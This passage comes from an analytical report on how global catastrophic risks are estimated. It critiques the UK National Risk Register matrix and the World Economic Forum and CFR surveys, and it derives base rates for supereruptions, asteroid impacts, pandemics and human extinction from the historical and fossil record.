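| B | 4.9% | 9,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 441 |
| C | 2% | 50 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 |
| D | 0.1% | 50,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 50 |

Risk A scores higher than B, although B has almost seven times as many expected deaths. This happens because their likelihoods are close but fall on either side of the 5% line, while their very different death tolls fall in the same band. Expected deaths can range from 50 (5% of 1,000) to 2,500 (25% of 10,000) in A's cell, and from 10 to 500 in B's. Where these ranges overlap, between 50 and 500, readers cannot tell from the scores alone which risk is larger.

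Narrower bands would reduce the overlap but not remove it. Combinations of chance and deaths with the same expected loss lie on a curve, while the cells are rectangles, so the curve always cuts through some of them. Cox found that analysts using typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten.

That test is strict, because a comparison fails whenever the scores leave any doubt about the order. The grid will often get the order right anyway. If risks are spread evenly across each band on a logarithmic scale, a risk drawn at random from A's cell will have fewer expected deaths than one drawn at random from B's about 8% of the time.

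The error rate can be far worse when the most harmful events are also the least likely. In a simpler grid, chance and harm both run from 0 to 1, and each is split into two bands at 0.5. A hazard with a chance of 0.65 and a harm of 0.10 rates "medium" because it is high on one scale, while a hazard with 0.375 on both scales rates "low". Yet the "low" hazard has more than twice the expected loss, which is chance times harm (0.14 against 0.065). If every hazard on the list has a chance and a harm that add up to 0.75, every "medium" hazard has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one, so tossing a coin would rank them more accurately than the grid does. Global catastrophic risks often have this pattern, since the events that would kill the most people tend to be the rarest.

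Multiplying the scores introduces another error, which affects risks C and D. One step up the likelihood scale means a chance roughly five times as high, and one step up the invented death scale means ten times as many deaths. The scores therefore behave like logarithms, so adding them would track expected deaths better than multiplying them. Risk D has 50 times the expected deaths of C, and adding ranks D higher, at 6 to 5, but multiplying ranks C higher, also at 6 to 5. Multiplication therefore lowers the ranking of very unlikely events with enormous death tolls, which are the risks that someone studying global catastrophes cares about most.

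### The planning defence

Defenders of the UK method can accept all of this and reply that officials never meant the grid as an exact ranking. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) calls the register a planning tool and not a prediction. Under the internal guide, officials used the grid to decide whether a risk was likely to need its own plan. For other risks, departments could rely on general preparations for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or power loss.

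The mistake over A and B matters little for that purpose. Both could kill thousands of people, so both require hospitals and emergency services that can handle thousands of casualties. A planner who knew the expected deaths exactly would probably prepare for the two in much the same way. Departments also rarely have precise probabilities, and a band of 5–25% describes what they know more accurately than a figure such as 11.3%.

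The defence is weaker for unlikely catastrophes. Under the internal guide, officials judged for themselves whether serious but less likely risks needed a specific plan, so the grid offers least guidance in the corner where most global catastrophic risks sit. Only single events were scored, and departments were asked to list separately the risks that might occur together or make one another worse. People do use the grid to rank risks, and the government's own guide lists the "most significant risks" on the basis of likelihood and impact. The method cannot support the comparisons needed to divide a budget according to positions on the grid.

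### How the method performed before COVID-19

Even as a planning tool, the grid is only as good as the scenarios behind it. Before COVID-19, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) had separate entries for pandemic influenza and emerging infectious disease. Pandemic influenza had the highest impact rating. In its scenario, up to half the population would have symptoms and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. Emerging infectious disease had a lower rating, and its scenario involved several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths.

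COVID-19 was an emerging infectious disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. That is over 2,000 times the worst case in the register's entry for such diseases, but well within the range for influenza. Officials had put a pandemic at the top of the grid, so the method seems to have worked if judged by broad category, but it seems to have failed badly if judged by the entry for new diseases. The main error came before any scoring, when officials assumed that a new disease would cause a contained outbreak and that only influenza would spread nationwide.

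The government reasoned that any respiratory virus would behave much like influenza, so a plan for influenza would largely work for other viruses of this kind. This was partly right, since influenza and COVID-19 both spread quickly at close range and put hospitals under pressure. But the UK COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It found that officials had relied too heavily on a single influenza scenario, had planned more to cope with the effects of a disease than to stop it from spreading, and had paid too little attention to how one risk can set off others. The Inquiry recommended replacing single worst-case scenarios with a wider range.

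Engineers had reached a similar view earlier. In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned a review of the method behind the 2019 assessment, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* sets out the lessons. The Academy recommended considering several scenarios for each risk and bringing the owners of different risks together to trace how one failure leads to another. It also wanted the timing of reviews to depend on how fast a risk changes, and decisions to depend more on impact and preparedness and less on likelihood. That last recommendation makes sense for building general capacity, because planners need to know what could overwhelm the system. It is less useful for ranking, because without likelihood analysts can't distinguish a remote catastrophe from a probable one.

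The government adopted many of the Academy's recommendations in its next assessment, finished in 2022. It replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic and extended the horizon for non-malicious risks from two years to five. It also began to score each risk's effect on the government's ability to deliver services. In 2025 officials switched to updating risk assessments as evidence arrives, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). The pandemic assessment now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread.

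The 2026 edition still has both entries. It gives an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease the same 5–25% likelihood as a pandemic, but an impact of 4, one level lower. The guide's examples of such outbreaks are Ebola and hantavirus. When a new virus appears, officials will again have to judge which of the two scenarios it resembles, possibly before anyone knows how easily it spreads.

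## Surveying perceived severity: the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, ranks global risks by asking people how severe they expect each one to be. It gives respondents no scenario to score, unlike the British system, and its main rankings don't rate likelihood separately. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, the 21st annual edition, ranks economic conflict between states first over the next two years and extreme weather first over the next ten. The results are a good guide to what a broad group of decision-makers worries about, but they are poor evidence of how likely any catastrophe is.

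### How the Forum makes the ranking

The Forum ran its Global Risks Perception Survey from 12 August to 22 September 2025 and received 1,564 responses. It kept 1,302 after removing duplicates, responses that took less than two minutes, and those that gave only personal details. Business people made up 38% of the sample, academics 24% and government officials 10%. Residents of Europe and North America made up 56%, while 7% lived in Southern Asia and 6% in sub-Saharan Africa. The Forum gives every respondent equal weight, so a different mix of people could produce a different ranking of risks.

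Respondents worked from a list of 33 risks chosen in advance. Two questions produced the main rankings:

1. Which single risk is likeliest to cause a serious worldwide crisis during 2026? The Forum counted the votes.
2. How severe is the likely impact of each risk over two years and over ten years, from 1 (low) to 7 (high)? The Forum took a simple average of the scores. At this stage 1,105 people rated at least one risk.

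Only the first question is about likelihood, and its answers are not probabilities. About 234 people (18%) chose geoeconomic confrontation, which means using tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rivals, as the most likely of the 33 risks, but any of them might have put its chance at 90% or at 20%. Splitting risks into separate entries also affects the order here. Six environmental risks shared about 15% of the vote, and a single "environmental crisis" entry might have come second.

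The two-year and ten-year lists rank risks by severity and give no probabilities. The World Economic Forum told respondents that severity meant the impact on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide, but the phrase "likely impact" can be read in two ways. Two respondents could agree that a nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening within two years and would be worse than anything else on the list. If one scores only the harm it would do and answers 7, while the other also allows for how unlikely it is and answers 1, their average of 4 reflects neither view.

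The results suggest that many respondents took likelihood into account or imagined fairly small events. "Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards" ranked 28th for the two-year horizon, behind inflation and online harms. Someone who pictured a nuclear war and scored only its damage would have placed it above both.

### The 2026 results

| Risk | Share of votes for 2026 | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank |
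|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 18% | 1 | 19 |
| State-based armed conflict | 14% | 5 | 12 |
| Extreme weather events | 8% | 4 | 1 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 4% | 30 | 5 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 2% | 24 | 3 |
| Natural resource shortages | 2% | 17 | 6 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 1% | 26 | 2 |
| Pollution | 1% | 9 | 10 |
| Infectious diseases | 1% | 27 | 22 |
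| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28 | 20 |
| Earthquakes, volcanoes and other non-weather disasters | 1% | 32 | 33 |

AI climbs 25 places between the two-year and ten-year rankings, more than any other risk. Respondents evidently expect it to do much more harm as it develops. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks low over two years because people see the danger as distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The first explanation fits badly with the vote on the likeliest crisis of 2026, in which AI came eighth. But the vote counted only each person's first choice, so about 50 people were enough to put AI eighth, while the two-year average also includes everyone who expects little harm from AI by 2028.

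The second explanation is more convincing. Misinformation ranked second over two years and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI contributes to both. The wording matters too. In the Forum's separate survey, which asked over 11,000 business leaders to pick five threats to their own country over the next two years, German executives chose AI most often. Both surveys also closed well before the AI-agent incidents of summer 2026.

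A risk can fall in rank even if respondents don't expect it to become less severe. Armed conflict drops from fifth to twelfth on the longer horizon because respondents expected other risks, mostly environmental and technological ones, to worsen by more. Geoeconomic confrontation was the only risk they expected to become less severe.

Ranks also make small differences look large. All 33 averages lie in the middle of the seven-point scale. If they were spread evenly over two points, adjacent risks would be about 0.06 apart, and a half-point gain relative to the others would move a risk up eight places. Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) note in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* that the margins of error in that year's edition were 1% to 2% of the average scores. Geoeconomic confrontation averaged 4.57 for the ten-year outlook in 2026, so a similar margin would be 0.05 to 0.09,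 about as large as the 0.06 gap between adjacent risks.

Rankings in the middle of the list can be unstable. Crime and illicit economic activity rose 16 places to 15th on the ten-year list in the 2025 edition, then fell 14 places to 29th a year later. The ten-year outlook for crime is unlikely to have worsened and recovered that much in two years.

### The map of connected risks

The Forum also publishes a map of how risks might trigger one another. The Forum showed each respondent ten random risks and asked them to name up to five other risks that each was likely to trigger. 934 people named at least one link. If everyone completed the task, about 283 people considered each risk (934 × 10 ÷ 33 risks). The map leaves out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents named. The size of each risk's dot depends on how many links people named to or from it.

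Inequality was the most connected risk for the second year running, closely followed by economic downturn. But the size of each dot reflects both causes and effects, so a large dot may mark a risk that starts many crises or one that many crises produce. An economic downturn, for instance, is an obvious result of a war, a pandemic or a failed supply chain.

Respondents also did not estimate how likely one risk was to trigger another. Someone who thinks a war might displace people adds one to the count, the same as someone who thinks it almost certainly would. An analyst can use the map to find interactions worth studying, but it lacks the numbers needed to calculate how much a great-power war would raise the chance of catastrophe.

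### Checking the rankings against events

The World Economic Forum says its report does not make predictions, and nobody can score a severity rating as a forecast. However, editions up to 2021 also rated likelihood, and readers can compare any edition's ranking of risks with what happened next.

Infectious disease ranked second for impact in the 2015 edition, after Ebola had spread through West Africa. In the 2019 and 2020 editions, it ranked tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. The 2020 edition came out in January, as COVID-19 was beginning to spread. In the 2021 edition, infectious disease ranked first for impact. Before 2020, respondents recognized that a pandemic would be severe but thought many other crises were more likely.

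The record on war is similar. Interstate conflict was not in the top ten in the January 2022 edition, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. By the 2025 edition, armed conflict was the leading concern for the year ahead.

The top risk on the two-year list has tended to match recent news. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), extreme weather ranked first in the 2022 edition and the cost of living in 2023, after prices surged. Misinformation then ranked first for two years. Geoeconomic confrontation rose from ninth to first in the 2026 edition, after a year of uncertainty over trade policy.

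The ten-year rankings have moved in the same way, though they ought to be steadier. Asset bubbles ranked near the top during the financial crisis of 2007–08 and dropped sharply once the economy recovered. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025*, armed conflict rose from 24th to 7th in 2010–11 and climbed again in 2014–15 as the Syrian war escalated. The report suggests that the start of the war might partly explain the first rise, but that can't be right if the rise was in the 2011 edition, because the Forum publishes in January and the war began that March. Shine and Atkinson (2025), in *How have the world's risks changed in the past 20 years*, an article for the Forum, point instead to the 15 armed conflicts already under way in 2010.

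Judging risks by current news is sometimes reasonable. Wars can last for years and spread, so a war in progress is a good reason to expect more fighting. This approach works badly for pandemics, because several years without one don't help much in predicting when the next will start. A planner who relied on the report's ranking would have focused most on pandemics just after one had begun.

Two studies that compared the Forum's likelihood ratings with events reached different conclusions. Szymanski and colleagues used the 2013 edition, in which over 1,000 experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each of 50 risks was over the next decade. They converted each average rating *L* to a probability with the formula (*L* − 1)/4, so a rating of 4 became 75%. They then searched news, academic articles and Wikipedia to find which risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012. A model that used the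 experts' ratings matched this record much better than one that treated all risks alike, and the researchers called the ratings a "nearly perfect forecast" of how often risks occur.

The test used only events that happened before the edition came out, so it was not a forecast. Experts who gave high ratings to whatever had been in the news would have done well. Many items were also lasting conditions, and it takes little foresight to predict that these will continue. In the model's simulations, for example, severe income disparity was active 90% of the time.

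The preprint *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* compares the likelihood ratings in the 2006 to 2024 editions with historical shocks and reports a consistent mismatch in most categories of risk. This result is more relevant to anyone using the rankings to look ahead, since it draws on many editions instead of one.

Any such test also needs a rule for deciding when a "global risk" has happened. *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports* (2019), which builds an alternative network of risks from events in online media, notes that most of these events are local and have regional effects. A tester who counts every regional flood will find extreme weather happening constantly, while one who counts only worldwide disasters will find that most of the listed risks have hardly ever happened.

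### What two decades of editions can show

The longest-running pattern is the rise of environmental concerns. Critical change to Earth systems and extreme weather have both been in the top six of the ten-year list in every edition since 2014. A result that holds for more than a decade is unlikely to come from one year's headlines or one unusual group of respondents.

Most other comparisons over time are less reliable because the Forum has changed the list often. *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (2017) found that around 20 risks disappeared or merged into others between the 2013 and 2017 editions. The Forum also split "unmanageable inflation or deflation" into two risks, and it renamed "mismanaged urbanization" and moved it from the environmental group to the geopolitical one. Biodiversity loss rose from 37th in 2009 to second in 2025, but the current list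 has only 33 places, so part of the rise comes from the list being shorter. The technology group has changed even more. In 2006 it included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields but had no separate entry for AI.

The Forum has also changed its questions. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018) records that for the 2013 to 2017 maps, the Forum asked which risks were most strongly connected. Respondents named pairs and did not have to say which risk caused which. The Forum now asks what each risk would trigger, so a link that appears only on the newer maps may be there because the question changed.

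Even with a fixed list of risks and fixed questions, the rankings could not show whether the world had become more dangerous, because the order would stay the same if every danger on the list doubled.

The Forum asks one question about the overall level of danger. In the 2026 edition, half of respondents expected the next two years to be "turbulent" or "stormy", meaning an elevated risk of global catastrophes or worse. That share was up 14 percentage points from a year earlier, while the share for the next ten years fell from 62% to 57%. The answer options give no numbers, so one respondent may call a risk "elevated" that another would call "moderate". Like movements of the Doomsday Clock, the symbolic countdown to catastrophe, these changes reflect shifts in opinion, which may not match changes in the danger itself.

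### A survey that asks about likelihood too

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asks about likelihood and impact separately in its annual Preventive Priorities Survey. In November 2025 it sent a list of 30 possible conflicts and crises to about 15,000 officials, academics and other experts, and about 620 (4%) replied. They rated each event's likelihood in 2026 and its impact on US interests as high, moderate or low. The Council then sorted the events into three priority tiers.

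Rating likelihood and impact separately shows why an event is on the list, which a single severity score can't. In Stares's *Conflicts to Watch in 2026*, respondents gave a severe crisis over Taiwan and armed clashes between Russia and NATO members an even chance each and rated both as high impact, which put them in the top tier. An armed confrontation in the South China Sea was in the second tier because respondents gave it high impact but low likelihood. An escalation of Sudan's civil war was also in the second tier, because respondents thought it the most likely event of all but gave it low impact.

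Sudan's position also shows the survey's narrow purpose. An event counts as low-impact if it affects a country of limited strategic importance to the United States, even if humanitarian consequences are severe. The survey leaves out public health crises and broad technological trends, so it cannot compare war with a pandemic. AI appears only as a means of attacking US infrastructure.

The likelihood ratings can at least be checked. Respondents rated 28 of the 30 events as moderately or highly likely, and "moderate" means an even chance. Taken literally, this implies that about 14 or more should happen during 2026. Some events will be hard to count because of their wording, since people can disagree about whether a war has "intensified".

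Comparing one year's survey with another's is harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Preventive Priorities Survey* page says that 2025 could be the most dangerous year in the survey's history, because more events than ever were rated both high in likelihood and high in impact. The 2025 and 2026 editions each had five such events. But the Council dropped six events, added six and significantly rewrote eight between the two editions, so the totals cover different sets of dangers.

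The three bands are also too broad for rare catastrophes. "Low" covers everything from improbable to highly unlikely, so an event with a 1% chance in the coming year and one with a 20% chance would get the same rating. Over 20 years, those annual chances of a war between nuclear powers would compound to 18% and 99%.

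## Estimating chances from the record: eruptions, impacts, pandemics and human survival

Analysts can calculate base rates for eruptions, asteroid impacts and natural pandemics from past events instead of relying on opinion. They disagree mostly about which events are missing from the record and which past years resemble the present.

### Supereruptions

A supereruption ejects at least a trillion tonnes of material. The two most recent known supereruptions were at Taupō in New Zealand about 26,500 years ago and at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Willis and colleagues estimate the annual chance at 6.7 in 100,000, or one supereruption every 15,000 years on average. The chance over a century is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.000067)^100, or about 0.67%.

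Earlier estimates were much lower. *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, 2004) lists 42 supereruptions from the past 36 million years. That is an average of one every 860,000 years, though the paper's published range runs from one every 714,000 years to one every 45,000. Over such long periods, erosion destroys many deposits and later rock buries others. The record of much younger eruptions is also incomplete. *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Deligne, Coles and Sparks, 2010) estimates that an eruption of magnitude 6, a hundredth the size of a supereruption, has only about a 20% chance of being on record if it happened before AD 1. An analyst who finds ten such eruptions from that period should therefore assume that about fifty took place.

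*The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) deals with gaps in the eruption record by discarding the years in which the record is poor. It groups eruptions by size and plots the running total for each group over time. If eruptions happen at a steady rate and geologists find them all, the plot is a straight line. A bend marks the date before which eruptions are missing, so the paper counts only later ones. For most sizes, this leaves roughly the last 2,000 years.

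For eruptions around magnitude 8, they counted four in the past 100,000 years, or one every 25,000 years. This rate was lower than the trend in smaller eruptions implied, and they suspected that about eight more had yet to be found. They then fitted a smooth curve to eruptions of all sizes, allowing for missing ones, and estimated one supereruption every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. That interval corresponds to a chance of 0.2% to 1.9% per century.

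This method assumes that the biggest eruptions follow the same curve as smaller ones. If they have a different cause, the smaller ones are poor evidence about them. Ice cores provide a separate check, because a huge eruption leaves sulphur in both Greenland and Antarctica. Willis and colleagues cite a team led by Jiamei Lin that found three supereruptions between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago, two of them with no known deposit on land. Dividing the period by three gives one every 17,000 years, and the team estimated one every 14,300. The rock and ice records agree, which is a good reason to prefer the recent figures.

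The 0.67% is the chance of an eruption, not of human extinction. Willis and colleagues expect hundreds of millions to billions of deaths, mainly from failed harvests, but they have low confidence in that range. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Toba did not do this, and *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption. If one supereruption in 1,000 ended humanity (an invented figure), the annual chance of extinction from supereruptions would be 6.7 in 100 million.

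### Asteroid impacts

How often asteroids hit Earth depends so much on their size that a single figure for all of them is of little use. The intervals in this table come from Willis and colleagues.

| Diameter | Area devastated | Average interval | Annual chance | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | A city | 100 years | 1% | 63% |
| 300 metres | A country | 100,000 years | 0.001% | 0.1% |
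| 3 kilometres | The whole world | 10 million years | 0.00001% | 0.001% |

These intervals are rough. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one impact by an object of at least 5 kilometres every 6 million years, which is more frequent than the table's figure for a smaller, 3-kilometre object. By either figure, a globally disastrous impact is far less likely than a supereruption.

Astronomers can also improve on the base rate by looking for asteroids. They have found many of the most dangerous ones and ruled out collisions with them for the foreseeable future, so the chance of a large asteroid impact this century is lower than the long-run average. The remaining risk comes from objects that nobody has found. Comets are harder to detect early, and Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* (2025) warns that vast numbers of smaller asteroids remain unknown. One such asteroid exploded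 without warning over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people. Willis and colleagues are confident that detection work has reduced the risk, but they can't say by how much because nobody knows how many dangerous objects are still undiscovered.

### What human survival rules out

Human extinction has never happened, so there are no cases to count. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's long survival instead. If the annual extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is:

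*P* = *e*^(−*μt*)

This is the continuous version of the formula (1 − *h*)^*T*. If the annual chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, then over 200,000 years, roughly the age of the oldest modern human fossils from Ethiopia, *μt* would be 14.3 and the chance of survival would be below one in a million. A rate that high is almost impossible to reconcile with human survival. At 1 in 87,000 a year, *μt* would be 2.3 and the chance of survival about 10%, so that rate is unlikely but possible.

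The bound depends on when the count starts:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual rate that gives a 10% chance of survival | Annual rate that gives about a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

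The bottom row gives the tightest limit, but it requires the assumption that earlier human species faced much the same risk as ours.

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The 10% is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the true rate is higher than that. To calculate the second chance, an analyst would also need to say how plausible each rate was before looking at the survival record.

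The method has the advantage of covering every natural hazard at once, including those nobody has identified. It also provides a check on individual hazards. Most supereruptions, for example, must be survivable, because if every one killed everyone and they happened every 15,000 years on average, humanity would have had less than a two-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years.

### The survivorship objection

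Critics can object that only survivors can do this calculation, so humans might simply have been lucky. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, every species that studies its own past will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of survivorship bias with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. In the simplest, science depends on one chance step. Suppose that step takes a million years on average, while species typically die out after 1,000. Very few species would reach science, and those that did would have taken only about 1,000 years. Humans have survived much longer than that, so a high extinction rate is still improbable. In this model, survivorship bias loosens the bound of 1 in 14,000 only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

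The objection succeeds only if early science is nearly impossible. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that develops it will have survived that long, and the record contains no information about the extinction rate. A model in which science requires a long sequence of steps has almost the same effect. With 16 steps, the chance of reaching science within 100,000 years could be below 0.02%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it unreasonable to be so confident that science could not have developed earlier. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

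That evidence is suggestive, but art and tools are much weaker evidence than dated fossils. The comparison with other species is stronger, because another mammal's extinction has little effect on whether humans are around to study it. The highest typical rate the researchers cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. Species on the human branch of the family tree typically lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Both figures are well within the bounds.

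This calculation does not apply to new technology, because it assumes that the risk has stayed the same or fallen, and people have had nuclear weapons for only 81 of the 200,000 years. If the extinction risk were 2.8% a year, humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving 81 years, but about a 94% chance of dying out within the next century. Surviving the nuclear age so far therefore rules out only very high annual risks, and the few years of experience with advanced AI rule out even less.

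The bound still gives some information about old hazards in new conditions. Someone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must explain how modern conditions made it at least 14 times as dangerous as before, or 870 times on the tightest bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but acknowledge that this comparison is much more speculative than the bound.

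### Pandemics since 1600

Pandemics happen often enough to be counted, but the conditions behind them keep changing. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) listed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics. They had death tolls and durations for 182 of the 395, and knew that another 108 had each killed fewer than 10,000 people.

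Researchers ranked epidemics by intensity, defined as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. The 1918 influenza, with an assumed 32 million deaths over three years, had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year.

Their estimate combines the intensity of epidemics with the number that start each year. Intensity follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for much of the harm. At the upper end, an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as common. On the fitted curve, roughly one epidemic in 280 is at least as intense as the 1918 influenza. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period. Around 1918, about three started each year, which gives an estimated 1.1% annual chance of one at least as intense as that influenza. From 2000 to 2019, about 0.7 started each year, which lowers the estimate to 0.25%.

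By this measure, the annual chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 is now less than a quarter of what it was then, or one every 400 years and a 22% chance per century. But the estimate combines the recent number of epidemics with severities from before 1945. Since then, modern medicine may have made epidemics less deadly, and air travel may have made them spread further. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider consistent with recent trends, the interval would fall to 127 years. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens.

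The study's best-known result is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in one's lifetime. The researchers estimated COVID-19's actual intensity at 0.33 deaths per 1,000 people a year, which they expect about once in 59 years. But the 38% is for a pandemic eight times as intense, an adjustment they made to allow for deaths that lockdowns and other measures may have prevented. They expect a pandemic of that intensity about once in 209 years, which over a 100-year lifetime gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/209)^100, or 38%. The same formula gives an 82% chance of a pandemic of COVID-19's actual intensity.

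### Why averages mislead

Suppose nine epidemics kill 10,000 people each and a tenth kills 10 million. The tenth raises the average from 10,000 deaths to about a million, but neither average is a good guide to how many people the eleventh will kill. An analyst who had seen only the first nine would have had no reason to suspect that the average was about to rise so much.

The historical record has the same pattern. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Their median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The three largest epidemics account for almost three quarters of the deaths, and the Black Death alone accounts for 39%. Without the Black Death, the mean would be 3.0 million.

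Cirillo and Taleb, who had earlier found similar behaviour in war deaths, measured how slowly the probability of an epidemic falls as the death toll rises. Their tail parameter was 1.62. Any value of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, meaning the average would keep climbing as the record grew. Since no disease can kill more people than are alive, they used the world's population as an upper limit in the calculation. This raised the estimated mean from 4.9 million deaths to 7 million. They also changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, and separately dropped up to seven epidemics at random. The parameter consistently implied an apparently infinite mean, but its standard error was 0.52, so a true value below 1 is quite possible.

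Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, could also describe the same 72 epidemics. A power law, which Cirillo and Taleb favour, fitted the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but the log-normal fitted significantly better once smaller ones were included. Corral also found that the power law's exponent kept changing with the minimum death toll for including an epidemic, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal.

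The dispute matters less for the average death toll than for pandemics worse than any on record, to which the power law gives a higher probability. If Corral's fitted curve is cut off at the size of today's population, its mean is roughly 11 million deaths, over twice the recorded average. Both approaches therefore suggest that the record understates the expected harm. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of the world's population and estimated that one would occur at least every 12,000 years. No epidemic in their data came close to that death toll, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape at that scale.

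### Choices that change the answer

An analyst who counts large pandemics instead of fitting a curve still has to choose a start date and a threshold. The next table applies several choices to Cirillo and Taleb's list, using their central estimates and counting up to 2020.

| Start of count | At least 10 million deaths | At least 1% of world population | At least 10% of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
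| 429 BC | 6 events, 0.25% a year | 7 events, 0.29% a year | 2 events, 0.08% a year |
| 1500 | 4 events, 0.77% a year | 4 events, 0.77% a year | None |
| 1850 | 3 events, 1.8% a year | 2 events, 1.2% a year | None |

With the threshold of 10 million deaths, moving the start date from 429 BC to 1850 makes the annual chance of a pandemic seven times as high. Part of the increase is due to population growth, since 10 million deaths was about 5% of humanity in Roman times and is a far smaller share now. With a threshold of 1% of humanity, the increase is only fourfold. With a 10% threshold, the trend reverses, because the only two events are the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth.

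If the annual chance of such a pandemic were as high as 0.44%, there would still be a 10% chance, by the survival formula, of seeing none in the 520 years since 1500. The long-run figure of 0.08% is well below 0.44%, so the lack of such a pandemic since 1500 gives little reason to think the risk has fallen.

Missing early events distort the comparison further. Only 12 of the 72 epidemics began before 1500, although those years make up almost 80% of the period. Ancient outbreaks can hardly have been that rare. Chroniclers were more likely to record a large plague than a local one, so the early record probably gives too low a frequency and too high an average severity. Cirillo and Taleb tried deleting events at random, but that doesn't test for this bias because the real gaps are concentrated in the early centuries. Their tail estimate should be less distorted than a simple average, because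 it uses only epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths.

The way analysts measure severity can even reverse which period looks worse. Here are three pandemics from the same list:

| Measure | Antonine Plague, 165–180 | Black Death, 1331–1353 | Influenza, 1918–1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 7.5 million | 137.5 million | 58.5 million |
| Share of world population | 3.7% | 35% | 2.5% |
| Deaths per year | 0.5 million | 6.0 million | 19.5 million |
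| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | 2.3 | 15 | 8.5 |

The Black Death killed more people than the 1918 influenza, and a larger share of the population, but it lasted much longer, so the influenza killed over three times as many people per year. The Antonine Plague, which struck the Roman Empire in the second century, killed far fewer people than the influenza but a larger share of those alive. Whether the second century or the early twentieth ranks as worse therefore depends on the measure. By intensity, the measure that Marani and colleagues use, the influenza again ranks as worse. Its intensity here is higher than their figure of 5.7 mainly because Cirillo and Taleb assume a larger death toll.

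The total share of the population killed is the better guide to each person's chance of dying, while intensity is more relevant to whether hospitals and governments could cope. Even the ranking by share is uncertain, because estimates for the influenza range from 17 million to 100 million deaths. The upper estimate would be 4.3% of the world's population, more than the central estimate for the Antonine Plague.

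## Estimating risks that have no precedent: AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war

No nuclear war between major powers, engineered pandemic that ends civilization or permanent loss of control over AI has ever happened, so analysts have no historical base rate for these events. Instead, they break each catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these conditional probabilities. They also count precursors, such as false alarms, that are common enough to leave a record. Where neither method gives usable figures, some analysts describe how the catastrophe could happen without estimating its probability.

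### A fault tree for nuclear war

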